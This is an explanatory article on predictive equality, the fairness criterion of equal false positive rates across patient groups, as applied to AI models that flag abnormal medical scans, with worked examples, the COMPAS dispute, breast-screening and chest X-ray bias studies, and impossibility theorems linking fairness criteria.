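# Predictive equality (equal false positive rates) as a fairness criterion for flagging abnormal medical scans

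## What predictive equality requires of a model that flags scans

Predictive equality is a fairness criterion for systems that sort people into two classes. A model that reads medical scans meets this criterion when it flags people without the disease at the same rate in every patient group, whether the groups are defined by sex, age, ethnicity or something else. A flag marks a scan as abnormal and in need of further attention. A flag on a person without the disease is a false positive, which can lead to unnecessary scans or biopsies. The criterion grew out of an argument about criminal justice and applies only partly to radiology.

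### From scan to score to flag

Most of these models give each scan a numerical score, which is higher for scans that look more abnormal. Someone then chooses a decision threshold, and the software flags every scan that scores at or above it.

In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues ran a commercial program on 249,402 breast screening examinations from the Region of Southern Denmark. The program scored each X-ray view from 0 to 100%, and the researchers used the highest score for the whole examination. They set one threshold at 79.75%, where the program found the same share of cancers as the radiologists who read the images first. At a threshold of 80.99%, the same model missed 19 more cancers and falsely flagged roughly 450 fewer examinations.

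Predictive equality is a condition on flags at a stated threshold, not on raw scores, because scores can be misread as probabilities and their scales differ between studies. A score of 80% in this program does not mean an 80% chance of cancer. Of the examinations it flagged at the lower threshold, 17.5% belonged to women with cancer. A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used software from the same company with a threshold of 40 out of 100. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes a rival product whose scores run from 1 to 10, scaled so that each score covers about a tenth of screening mammograms.

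Two kinds of model produce such scores. A classifier learns from scans that experts have labelled as diseased or healthy, and it can recognise only the types of disease its labels cover. A healthy-only detector (technically, unsupervised anomaly detection) learns from healthy scans alone and flags departures from them, so in principle it can detect a disease that nobody labelled. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six such detectors on nearly 3,000 brain MRI scans from healthy people aged 6 to 89. Some try to rebuild a scan from what they have learned about healthy brains and measure where the rebuilt version differs from the original. Others compare the scan's features with those of healthy scans.

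These brain detectors give an anomaly score to every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, and apply the threshold to each voxel. The false positive rate in such a study is therefore the share of healthy voxels that the detector marks, whereas a breast screening study counts examinations or women. Comparing the two kinds of rate requires checking the unit first.

Healthy-only detection traditionally sets its threshold by false positive rate. Frotscher and colleagues note that classical anomaly detection fixes the highest acceptable rate in advance and picks the threshold to match. This controls the rate across all healthy people but doesn't ensure that it is equal between groups of them.

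### The four possible outcomes

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 1% of them have the disease. The model flags 80% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they have the disease and whether the model flags them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disease | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
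| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The standard measures are ratios of numbers in this table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the group that has the disease: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Specificity is its complement, here 95%.
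- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 80 of 575, or about 14%.

The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 495 healthy people who were flagged, who make up 5% of the healthy and 86% of the flagged. Healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1 in this example, so even a 5% error rate among them produces far more false flags than the 80 correct ones. A patient who has just been flagged will want to know the PPV, but predictive equality concerns the FPR, which is the chance, before the scan, that a healthy person will be flagged.

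The FPR in real breast screening is lower than in the example. In the Danish data it was 2.5% at the lower threshold, with cancer in 0.8% of examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an FPR of 1.5% both with and without the software in a large Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening. Even at these rates most flags are false, as the Danish PPV of 17.5% shows.

Imaging papers also commonly report the AUROC, which cannot be calculated from a single table. The AUROC is the probability that a random diseased scan scores higher than a random healthy one, and it is 100% for perfect scores and 50% for uninformative ones (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). In the example there are 990,000 ways to pair a sick person with a healthy one. In 76% of the pairs the model flags only the sick person, so the ranking is right. In 1% it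 flags only the healthy person, so the ranking is wrong. In the other 23% it flags both or neither, and the table does not show who scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 76% to 99%.

This gap between ranking and flagging matters for any audit by group, because two groups can have the same AUROC even when healthy members of one score closer to the threshold and cross it more often. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) gives this as its reason for working at a fixed threshold, noting that one group can have both higher sensitivity and a higher FPR than another despite a similar AUROC.

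### The formal condition

For two groups a and b, predictive equality is the condition

P(flag | no disease, group a) = P(flag | no disease, group b)

The vertical bar means "given", so each side is the FPR of one group. With more than two groups, all of them must have the same FPR. Specificity is one minus the FPR, so equal specificity is the same condition. Whether the condition holds depends on the threshold. For example, two groups of healthy people may score above 80 equally often but above 40 at quite different rates.

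The condition involves only the "no disease" row of the table, so a model can satisfy it and still miss more cases in one group than in another. Suppose that in a second group of 10,000 people, again with 100 sick, the model flags 495 of the healthy but only 50 of the sick. Predictive equality holds exactly, but the model misses 50 cases in this group against 20 in the other, and the PPV falls from 14% to 9%. A difference in prevalence would also make the two PPVs differ, even with no change in either error rate.

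Predictive equality also sets no limit on the FPR itself. An FPR of 5% in both groups satisfies it, and so does 40% in both. A model that flags nobody satisfies it, with an FPR of zero in every group, but finds no disease. A model that flags everybody also satisfies it, as does one that ignores the scan and flags 5% of people at random. The model that flags nobody can even have high overall accuracy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that it is right more than 99% of the time for a cancer found in under 1% of people.

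They worry more about what they call levelling down, which is making the better-served group worse off to reach equality. If group a has an FPR of 5% and group b has an FPR of 8%, a developer can close the gap by raising group a's to 8%. If group a has 9,900 healthy members, this adds 297 false flags without benefiting anyone in group b.

A falling FPR is not always an improvement either. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with criminal risk scores by deliberately giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. This lowered the FPR for Black defendants to match that of white defendants, but it also reduced the AUROC from 76% to 57%, barely better than chance. They also observed that the FPR falls when more low-risk people enter the pool. In the screening example, if another 5,000 healthy people attend and none is flagged, the FPR drops from 5% to 3.3%, although the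 same 495 people still get a false alarm.

### The dispute that produced the name

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years, counting any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had such a score, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Among white defendants with no new arrest, 349 of 1,488 did, a rate of 23.5%. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants.

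Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's tables support this, with a PPV of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides calculated correctly but used different denominators. A later re-analysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica's dataset included too many reoffenders, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the PPV but had little effect on the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

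Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defined "error rate balance" as equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, and proved that it conflicts with equal PPV when prevalence differs. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the name "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates alone. They found that the decision rule that prevents the most violent crime while meeting this criterion needs a separate risk threshold for each group. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, treated "predictive equality" and "false positive error rate balance", which they credited to Chouldechova, as the same criterion. The similar-sounding "predictive parity" is a different criterion, which requires equal PPV.

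Predictive equality has had critics from the start. Corbett-Davies and Goel, two of the five people who wrote the 2017 paper that named it, argued in 2018 that differences in false positive rates reflect how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions. The philosopher Robert Long went further in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), arguing that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness.

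### When the flag leads to a test

A high COMPAS score is bad for any defendant, including one who would reoffend, because the defendant is detained while other people get most of the benefit. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call such predictions "polar", because the person concerned always prefers the same end of the scale. In much of medicine, patient and doctor share an interest in an accurate answer, because a patient wants a scan flagged if there is a tumour but not otherwise. Paulus and Kent conclude that fairness criteria of this kind matter mainly for polar decisions, and that elsewhere the concern should be biased data and models that work worse for some groups.

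*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening to show how equalising error rates can harm patients when the burdens and benefits of a test fall on the same person. In its example, a blood test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%. Testing everyone above that threshold misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Setting the threshold at 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients brings both figures to 0.7%, but it also sends some white patients to a test that is not worthwhile for them and denies one to some Asian patients who would benefit. The example equalises rates of missed disease, but using separate thresholds to equalise false positive rates has the same drawback.

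The argument against forcing false positive rates to be equal assumes that risk estimates are accurate for each patient, but a model's scan scores may not be. If a model flags more healthy people in one group because their scans came from an older machine, the extra flags do not reflect extra risk, and those people undergo tests for no benefit. A gap in false positive rates in imaging is therefore worth investigating, even for someone who accepts the argument.

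The label is also better defined for scans than in the criminal case. Detention itself changes whether a person is arrested again, as Long notes, so the correct decision is hard to define. A biopsy does not change whether the tumour was there. But people whose scans are not flagged rarely get a biopsy, so their labels have to come from follow-up. Kühl and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if none was found before her next screening or within 24 months.

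The harm from a false positive depends on what the clinic does with the flag. In Swedish breast screening, if either of two radiologists flags a woman's images, the images go to a consensus discussion before she can be recalled for more tests. If a model's flags lead to the same discussion, many of its false positives will take up a few minutes of radiologists' time without affecting the woman.

A flag can be an advantage when care is scarce. Paulus and Kent class the rationing of care as a polar decision in which patients want a high score. If a hospital has too few MRI appointments and gives them to flagged patients first, a group with a higher FPR gets more of the appointments, including some that its members do not need. Lending is similar. In the credit data that Verma and Rubin analysed, a false positive is a good rating for someone with bad credit. The classifier gave a good rating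 to 70% of men with bad credit and 55% of women with bad credit, so the higher FPR favoured men.

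## Choosing which error rate to equalise

Lowering the decision threshold for one patient group lets the model detect more disease in that group, but also makes it falsely flag more of the group's healthy members. An auditor who finds that error rates differ between groups therefore has to decide which error rate matters more. Predictive equality prioritises the false positive rate. The main alternative, equal opportunity, requires equal sensitivity, so that the model misses the same share of sick people in every group.

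In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) favour equal sensitivity where a miss denies patients help, and equal specificity where a false alarm leads to harm, such as an unnecessary biopsy. In most medical imaging, both kinds of error cause harm, so someone still has to judge which harm is larger.

### The case for putting false positives first

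Nearly everyone who attends population screening is healthy, and so are most of the people called back. In the United States, radiologists recall about 12% of women after a digital mammogram and find cancer in 4.4% of those they recall, according to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022). In England, about 4% of women are recalled. About 77% of those recalled, or around 65,000 women a year, turn out not to have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*.

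Most people screened are healthy, so even a small gap in FPR affects many of them. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups are screened, and 1% of each group has cancer. If the FPR is 5% in one group and 7% in the other, the model falsely flags 198 more people in the second group. If sensitivity differs by the same two points, the model misses two more cancers in the group with the lower sensitivity. In this example, the FPR gap does more harm unless a missed cancer is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The FPR can also be estimated more precisely than sensitivity, because there are more healthy people than people with cancer.

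The case for equalising false positive rates is strongest when a flag works as a penalty. *Navigating Fairness in AI Radiology* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that screens the chest X-rays of student visa applicants to Australia for tuberculosis. A false positive could delay or block a healthy applicant's visa and would bring the applicant no benefit. In this scenario the false positive rate is 4% for most nationalities but 6% for Indian applicants. With 110,000 Indian applicants and a prevalence of 0.2%, the model would raise about 6,600 false alarms instead of 4,400, while finding about 213 real cases.

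In ordinary screening, a false alarm may lead to one more set of images or to a needle biopsy. Patients in the United States may also receive a bill. *Healthcare professionals' experiences* cites reviews that found raised anxiety about breast cancer up to three years after a false alarm. The FPR gives all these cases the same weight.

### Whether false alarms put people off screening

A false alarm that discourages someone from coming back for screening could lead to a missed cancer later. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, tested whether false alarms make women less likely to return, using 3.5 million mammograms from about a million women aged 40 to 73. The table gives its results as reported in I.M. Matters' *False-positive mammograms linked with reduced uptake of future screening* (2024).

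| Result of the mammogram | Share of all mammograms | Return to screening |
|---|---|---|
| True negative | 90.2% | 76.9% |
| False positive, extra imaging only | 5.8% | 1.9 points lower |
| False positive, early repeat advised | 2.7% | 15.9 points lower |
| False positive, biopsy advised | 1.3% | 10.0 points lower |

Most false alarms ended with extra imaging and hardly affected attendance. The largest fall followed advice to have a repeat mammogram in six months, which leaves a woman waiting for an answer. Only 56% came back after two such results in a row (Miglioretti, 2024, *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography*). The combined rows of the table imply that 1,000 screening mammograms produce about 98 false positives, and that about seven fewer women return than if all 98 had received a normal result.

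Even that figure may be too high, because the consortium had no data on follow-up at facilities outside its network. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024) also counted hospital mammograms in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, which covered 13,597 false referrals in the south of the Netherlands. Within three years, 81.2% of the eligible women had returned to the screening programme, and 91.3% had either returned or had a hospital mammogram. Women who had a needle biopsy returned to the programme less often than those who had only imaging (76.1% against 83.6%), but this difference disappeared when hospital mammograms were included. Many of the women who seemed to have been put off screening had moved to hospital care. The study had no comparison group of women with normal results, so it cannot show how large the deterrent effect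 is overall.

Staying away from later screening is riskier for women who have had a false positive, because they are more likely than other women to develop breast cancer. In a Swedish cohort of almost 500,000 women, *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found that 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others. This difference also suggests that some false positives are not simply mistakes. *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results* discusses two explanations: some of these women may be biologically more susceptible, and in others the follow-up tests may have missed a cancer that was already there.

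In the consortium's data, return rates after a false positive with advice to repeat the scan early fell by 20 to 25 percentage points among Asian and Hispanic women, compared with an average of 15.9. An accompanying editorial noted that the study had no data on income, insurance or language barriers, so the reason is unclear. If the difference is real, equal false positive rates would still leave these women with more of the harm.

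All this evidence comes from radiologists' decisions to recall women, so it applies to a model only to the extent that the model's flags lead to recalls.

### How a small gap grows over repeated rounds

People attend screening many times. If each round is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n rounds is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

Over ten rounds, an FPR of 5% gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive and an FPR of 7% gives a 52% chance, so a gap of two percentage points per round grows to nearly twelve.

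Independence is a strong assumption, but it predicts radiologists' cumulative false recalls fairly well. Ho and colleagues analysed almost 3 million US screening examinations. With annual digital mammography, 8.2% of examinations led to a false recall, which under independence would give a 57.5% chance of at least one false recall over ten years. Their model, which did not assume independence, estimated 56.3%. For tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the rate of 6.8% would give about 51%, and they estimated 49.6%.

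These averages combine women with very different risks. Among women in their forties who had annual tomosynthesis, the ten-year figure was 31.0% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67.3% for those with extremely dense breasts. Risk also differs between screening programmes. *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer* cites a 20% false-positive risk over ten screens, one every two years from age 50, or roughly 2.2% per round.

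Software's errors may be less independent from one round to the next. A radiologist can look at last year's images and see that a harmless spot has not changed, but a model that scores each examination afresh might flag the same spot every time. In the extreme case, the model flags the same 5% of healthy people in every round. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm then stays at 5%, but each of those people gets ten. The average number of false flags per healthy person is the same whether or not the same people are flagged each time: 0.5 over ten rounds at an FPR of 5%, and 0.7 at 7%. An auditor with repeat scans should therefore count the people falsely flagged as well as the false flags.

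### The case for putting missed disease first

A false alarm usually ends in an all-clear, whereas a missed cancer can go on growing. Many people would accept a hundred extra scans to find one cancer, though perhaps not a hundred biopsies. How many false alarms to accept for each cancer found is a value judgement. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* similarly describes the selection of a fairness metric as a policy choice.

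The argument from numbers also depends on low prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 healthy people for each sick one, so if two groups show equal gaps in both error rates, the false positive gap does more harm unless a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But most hospital chest X-rays show something wrong. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 39.8% of images in MIMIC-CXR and 10.0% in CheXpert, two large American collections, are labelled "No Finding". CheXpert therefore has nine abnormal images for every normal one, and equal gaps there would favour putting false positives first only if a false alarm were more than nine times as bad as a miss.

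Research on chest X-rays has concentrated on underdiagnosis, where a model labels a sick patient healthy. In the best-known study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues consider triage, where a patient labelled healthy goes to the back of the queue. A patient wrongly diagnosed with a disease at least sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake.

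They trained neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They trained each network five times from different random starting points and tested it on patients who were not in its training data. They used a single threshold for all groups and compared the share of sick patients in each group whom the model classified as healthy.

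In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on ethnicity and insurance, this share was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients in more than one of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Rates were also higher for women and younger patients in CheXpert and the combined data. In the NIH data, the rates were highest for men and for patients over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and note that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

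The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was merely less accurate would make more errors of both kinds. An auditor who looked only at false alarms would therefore have concluded that the models favoured women and the young.

### The dispute over prevalence and labels

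Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that differences in prevalence could produce much the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of the images of women over 40 carry the "No Finding" label, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40, depending on ethnicity. A model trained on such data will tend to score young patients as healthier. With one threshold for everyone, it will then label more young people healthy, so it will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms among them, even if no doctor has overlooked disease in the young. If this is the cause, adjusting the thresholds or reweighting the training data can correct it.

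If doctors did overlook disease in some groups, the training labels are wrong, and changing the threshold will not correct them. Bernhardt and colleagues think the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again. They also point out that the test images came from the same source as the training images, so their labels would contain the same mistakes. Suppose a radiologist missed a Black woman's pneumonia and her X-ray was labelled "No Finding". A model would then be marked wrong for detecting the pneumonia and right for missing it. Testing against such labels could therefore make an unfair model look fair or a fair one look unfair.

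The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, were also noisy. When other researchers compared some of the CheXpert labels with radiologists' annotations, the "No Finding" label had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, of only 0.76 out of 1.

Bernhardt and colleagues said that the experiment could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, but they did not say that the models were fair. A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), appeared alongside theirs. According to the magazine The Pathologist, Seyyed-Kalantari's team accepted several points, including those about prevalence and automatic labelling, but maintained that developers must deal with biases in the data before clinics use such models.

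The study shows that, judged by the recorded labels, a single threshold missed more disease in some groups than in others. A patient sent to the back of the queue is no better off if the cause is a difference in prevalence between groups. But the study does not establish that the models had learned to copy doctors' neglect of these groups, which would need a different remedy from a difference in prevalence.

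In a later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided some of the label problems by testing models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. They compared how often the models missed disease in each group, reasoning that such models will probably be used for screening or triage, where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. They assumed this ranking of harms and did not measure it, and the figures above suggest that it is debatable for breast screening.

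On 666 CheXpert images, their main model was about as accurate as three radiologists on three findings, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The team also used 39,053 Spanish images that physicians had labelled by hand, covering 48 findings. The rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. Some of the extreme results deserve caution, since the largest age gap, 100 points, was for a tracheostomy tube, which is a breathing tube rather than a disease and appeared in only 163 images.

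Hand labelling resolves the complaint about report-reading software but not the one about prevalence, because the researchers again used one threshold for all groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms.

### When a false positive is a missed disease

Readers can easily draw the opposite of the intended conclusion from the false positive rates in these chest X-ray papers, because "positive" means only that the model predicted the label it was trained on. If that label is a disease, a positive result is a flag. If the label is "No Finding", a positive result means that the model called the patient healthy, so a false positive is a sick patient it missed.

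In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 people are sick. The model classifies 20 of the sick people as healthy and 495 of the healthy people as sick. Its behaviour is the same in both columns below.

| | Label is "disease" | Label is "No Finding" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sick people called healthy | False negatives | False positives |
| 495 healthy people called sick | False positives | False negatives |
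| False positive rate | 495 of 9,900, or 5% | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Equal FPR across groups means | Equal rates of false alarm | Equal rates of missed disease |

Equal false positive rates on a "No Finding" label therefore amount to equal opportunity for detecting disease, and do not show whether predictive equality, as defined here, holds. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write that equal FPR is easy to achieve by adjusting thresholds, they mean the rate of missed disease. Predictive equality requires equal false negative rates for "No Finding", which they call overdiagnosis.

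The quickest way to tell which meaning a paper uses is to find the denominator. A rate divided by the number of sick patients measures missed disease, whatever the paper calls it. The words "underdiagnosis" and "overdiagnosis" are also a good guide. Some papers use both conventions. Yang and colleagues (2024) report a single "fairness gap" for each task, which is a gap in false positive rates for "No Finding" but in false negative rates for three named conditions. They explain the switch clearly, but a reader who goes straight to the charts could miss it.

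It also helps to check who counts as healthy. For a model that detects only pneumonia, the people "without the disease" include patients with a collapsed lung. Even the label "No Finding" means only that none of the listed diseases is present, and the list varies between datasets.

### From the action to the error rate

The choice of error rate should start from what the clinic does when the model flags a scan and what it does when the model doesn't. The next step is to work out whom each kind of error harms and how badly, and whether a human reader will catch the error before it affects the patient.

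In population screening, there is a good case for comparing false positive rates first if a flag sends a healthy person straight to further tests. The harm falls on people who were well when they came in, can recur at every screening round, and affects far more people than missed disease does. If radiologists review the flags before anyone is recalled, the rate to compare is the share of healthy people recalled after review. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 5% in one group and 7% in another, and radiologists dismiss four out of five false flags in both. The false recall rates are then 1% and 1.4%. The gap could widen again if radiologists are worse at dismissing false flags in one group.

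Sensitivity still needs checking, because a large enough gap in sensitivity can be more serious than a gap in FPR. With 10,000 people in each group and a prevalence of 1%, a one-percentage-point gap in FPR means 99 extra false alarms, and a ten-point gap in sensitivity means ten extra missed cancers. The FPR gap is then more serious only if a missed cancer is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would accept that valuation.

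In **emergency triage**, a flag moves a scan up the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. A healthy patient who is flagged gets an early reading and comes to little harm, but the people behind them in the queue wait longer. A sick patient who is not flagged also waits longer, perhaps with a bleed in the brain. Sensitivity should therefore come first. False positives still matter, because too many of them make the queue useless. Rajkomar and colleagues also warn that if alerts are less often correct for one group, staff may learn to ignore them for that group. PPV is the measure to watch for this.

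**Automatic sign-off of normal scans.** If the model does not flag a scan, the patient gets a normal report and no radiologist checks the images for disease the model missed. A false positive only sends a healthy patient's scan for the ordinary reading it would have had anyway. If false positive rates differ, a smaller share of healthy people in one group get faster results, which is a real but small disadvantage. Equal sensitivity should therefore come first, together with a strict limit on missed disease in every group, because sensitivity can be equal across groups and still too low.

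## Checking what equal false positive rates do to other fairness criteria

Disease prevalence mainly determines whether a model with equal false positive rates can also meet other fairness criteria. All the common criteria can hold at once when two groups have the same prevalence, but when one group has more disease, some criteria conflict with equal false positive rates, and an auditor has to choose between them.

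### What each criterion compares

Each criterion picks out certain people in every group and requires the same share of them to have a certain outcome.

| Criterion | People it looks at | Share that must be equal | Compatible with equal FPR when prevalence differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Flagged | Only if sensitivity is lower where disease is more common, or the flags are uninformative |
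| Equal opportunity | People with the disease | Flagged | Yes |
| Equalized odds | People with the disease and people without it, separately | Flagged | Yes, it includes equal FPR |
| Predictive parity | Flagged people | Have the disease | Only if sensitivity is lower where disease is more common |
| Calibration | People with the same score | Have the disease | Only in special cases, if one threshold applies to everyone |

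For example, two groups have 10,000 people each, with a prevalence of 1% in one and 2% in the other. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy.

| | 1% group | 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 200 |
| Sick people flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy people | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 490 |
| All people flagged | 575 | 650 |
| PPV | 13.9% | 24.6% |

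This model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive equality, which together make up equalized odds. The two criteria are compatible at any prevalence because equal opportunity concerns only sick patients and predictive equality concerns only healthy ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers equalized odds well suited to disease prediction, where predictions can be compared with a known truth. It advises against using equal opportunity alone where false positives matter, because that criterion ignores them. Its example is a model that chooses which employees to dismiss, where a false positive means a good worker loses their job.

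Demographic parity fails in the example, because the model flags 5.75% of one group and 6.5% of the other. To flag 575 people in each group while keeping the FPR at 5%, it could find only 85 of the 200 sick people in the group with 2% prevalence, a sensitivity of 42.5%. A group with more disease needs more flags, so demographic parity is a poor goal for diagnosis.

Defrance and De Bie (2023) worked out which fairness criteria can hold together when prevalence differs between groups. They list demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal FPR as a possible combination, but by their equations it can hold only if sensitivity equals the FPR. Such a model flags sick and healthy people at the same rate, so its flags don't help tell them apart. They depart from the usual terms by calling equal FPR "false positive parity" and using "predictive equality" for an equal share of disease among unflagged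 people.

### Why equal PPV conflicts with equal error rates

The PPVs in the example differ although both error rates are equal. In a group of N people with prevalence p, the numbers of correct and false flags are

correct flags = N × p × sensitivity

false flags = N × (1 − p) × FPR

For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

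FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of disease. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, their false positive rates must be proportional to these odds.

Lowering the 2% group's PPV to 13.9% would equalise PPV but make that group's flags less reliable. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, the FPR would have to rise to 10.1%, producing 990 false flags instead of 490 without finding any more cases. Alternatively, the FPR could stay at 5% and sensitivity could fall to 39.6%, but the model would then find only 79 of the 200 sick people.

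Chouldechova also suggests that leaving the PPVs unequal may be the best choice in some cases. With COMPAS, equalising both PPV and FPR would have meant rating about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend as low risk. In screening, unequal PPVs do little harm if doctors know about them. They can tell patients in one group that about one in seven flags turns out to be disease, and patients in the other that about one in four does.

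Equal false positive rates conflict more with equal PPV and sensitivity where disease is common, as in hospital chest X-rays. At a prevalence of 80% the odds of disease are 4, and at 90% they are 9. If two groups with these prevalences had the same PPV and sensitivity, the false positive rate would be 2.25 times as high in the group with 90% prevalence.

### The theorem about calibrated scores

Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. It requires that people with the same score are equally likely to have the disease, whatever their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which exactly 10% of the people with a score of 10% must be sick in each group, and likewise for every other score. It adds two conditions. The average score of healthy people must be the same in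 both groups, and so must the average score of sick people. These are the average-score versions of equal FPR and equal sensitivity, respectively.

They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts perfectly. The reason is that a calibrated score has an average equal to the group's prevalence. Let h be the average score of healthy people and s the average score of sick people. Then

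p = p × s + (1 − p) × h

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = h/(1 − s)

If h and s are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (h = 0 and s = 1).

For instance, suppose healthy people have an average score of 0.8% in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, sick people must average 20.8% in the group where 1% are sick and 60.8% in the group where 2% are.

Equal prevalence makes it possible to meet all three conditions, but does not ensure it. When prevalence is equal, a score that assigns that prevalence to every patient meets all three, but a doctor can't use it to tell patients apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a radiologist's estimates of risk.

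The conflict remains if calibration is replaced with a weaker requirement, that the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference in their prevalence. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) found that this requirement is incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule out a calibrated score that equalises only the FPR. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) cites a 2017 result by Pleiss and colleagues that a calibrated score can equalise one error rate, but essentially only by randomising some of the model's predictions. Few patients would accept a partly random reading of their scan to make error rates equal.

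### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long, a philosopher who denies that equal false positive rates track fairness, starts from how a calibrated score with a single threshold behaves. In a simple example, a screening model gives everyone a risk of either zero or 10%, and these risks are accurate in both groups. The clinic flags everyone with a 10% risk.

| | 1% group | 2% group |
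|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk, all flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sick people among them | 100 | 200 |
| Healthy people among them | 900 | 1,800 |
| FPR | 9.1% | 18.4% |

One group has twice the false positive rate of the other, even though every flagged person has the same risk. To bring the 2% group's rate down to 9.1%, the clinic would have to leave 1,010 of its people at 10% risk unflagged, 101 of whom would be sick, while still flagging everyone with that risk in the other group. Long objects to treating people differently when their risk is the same.

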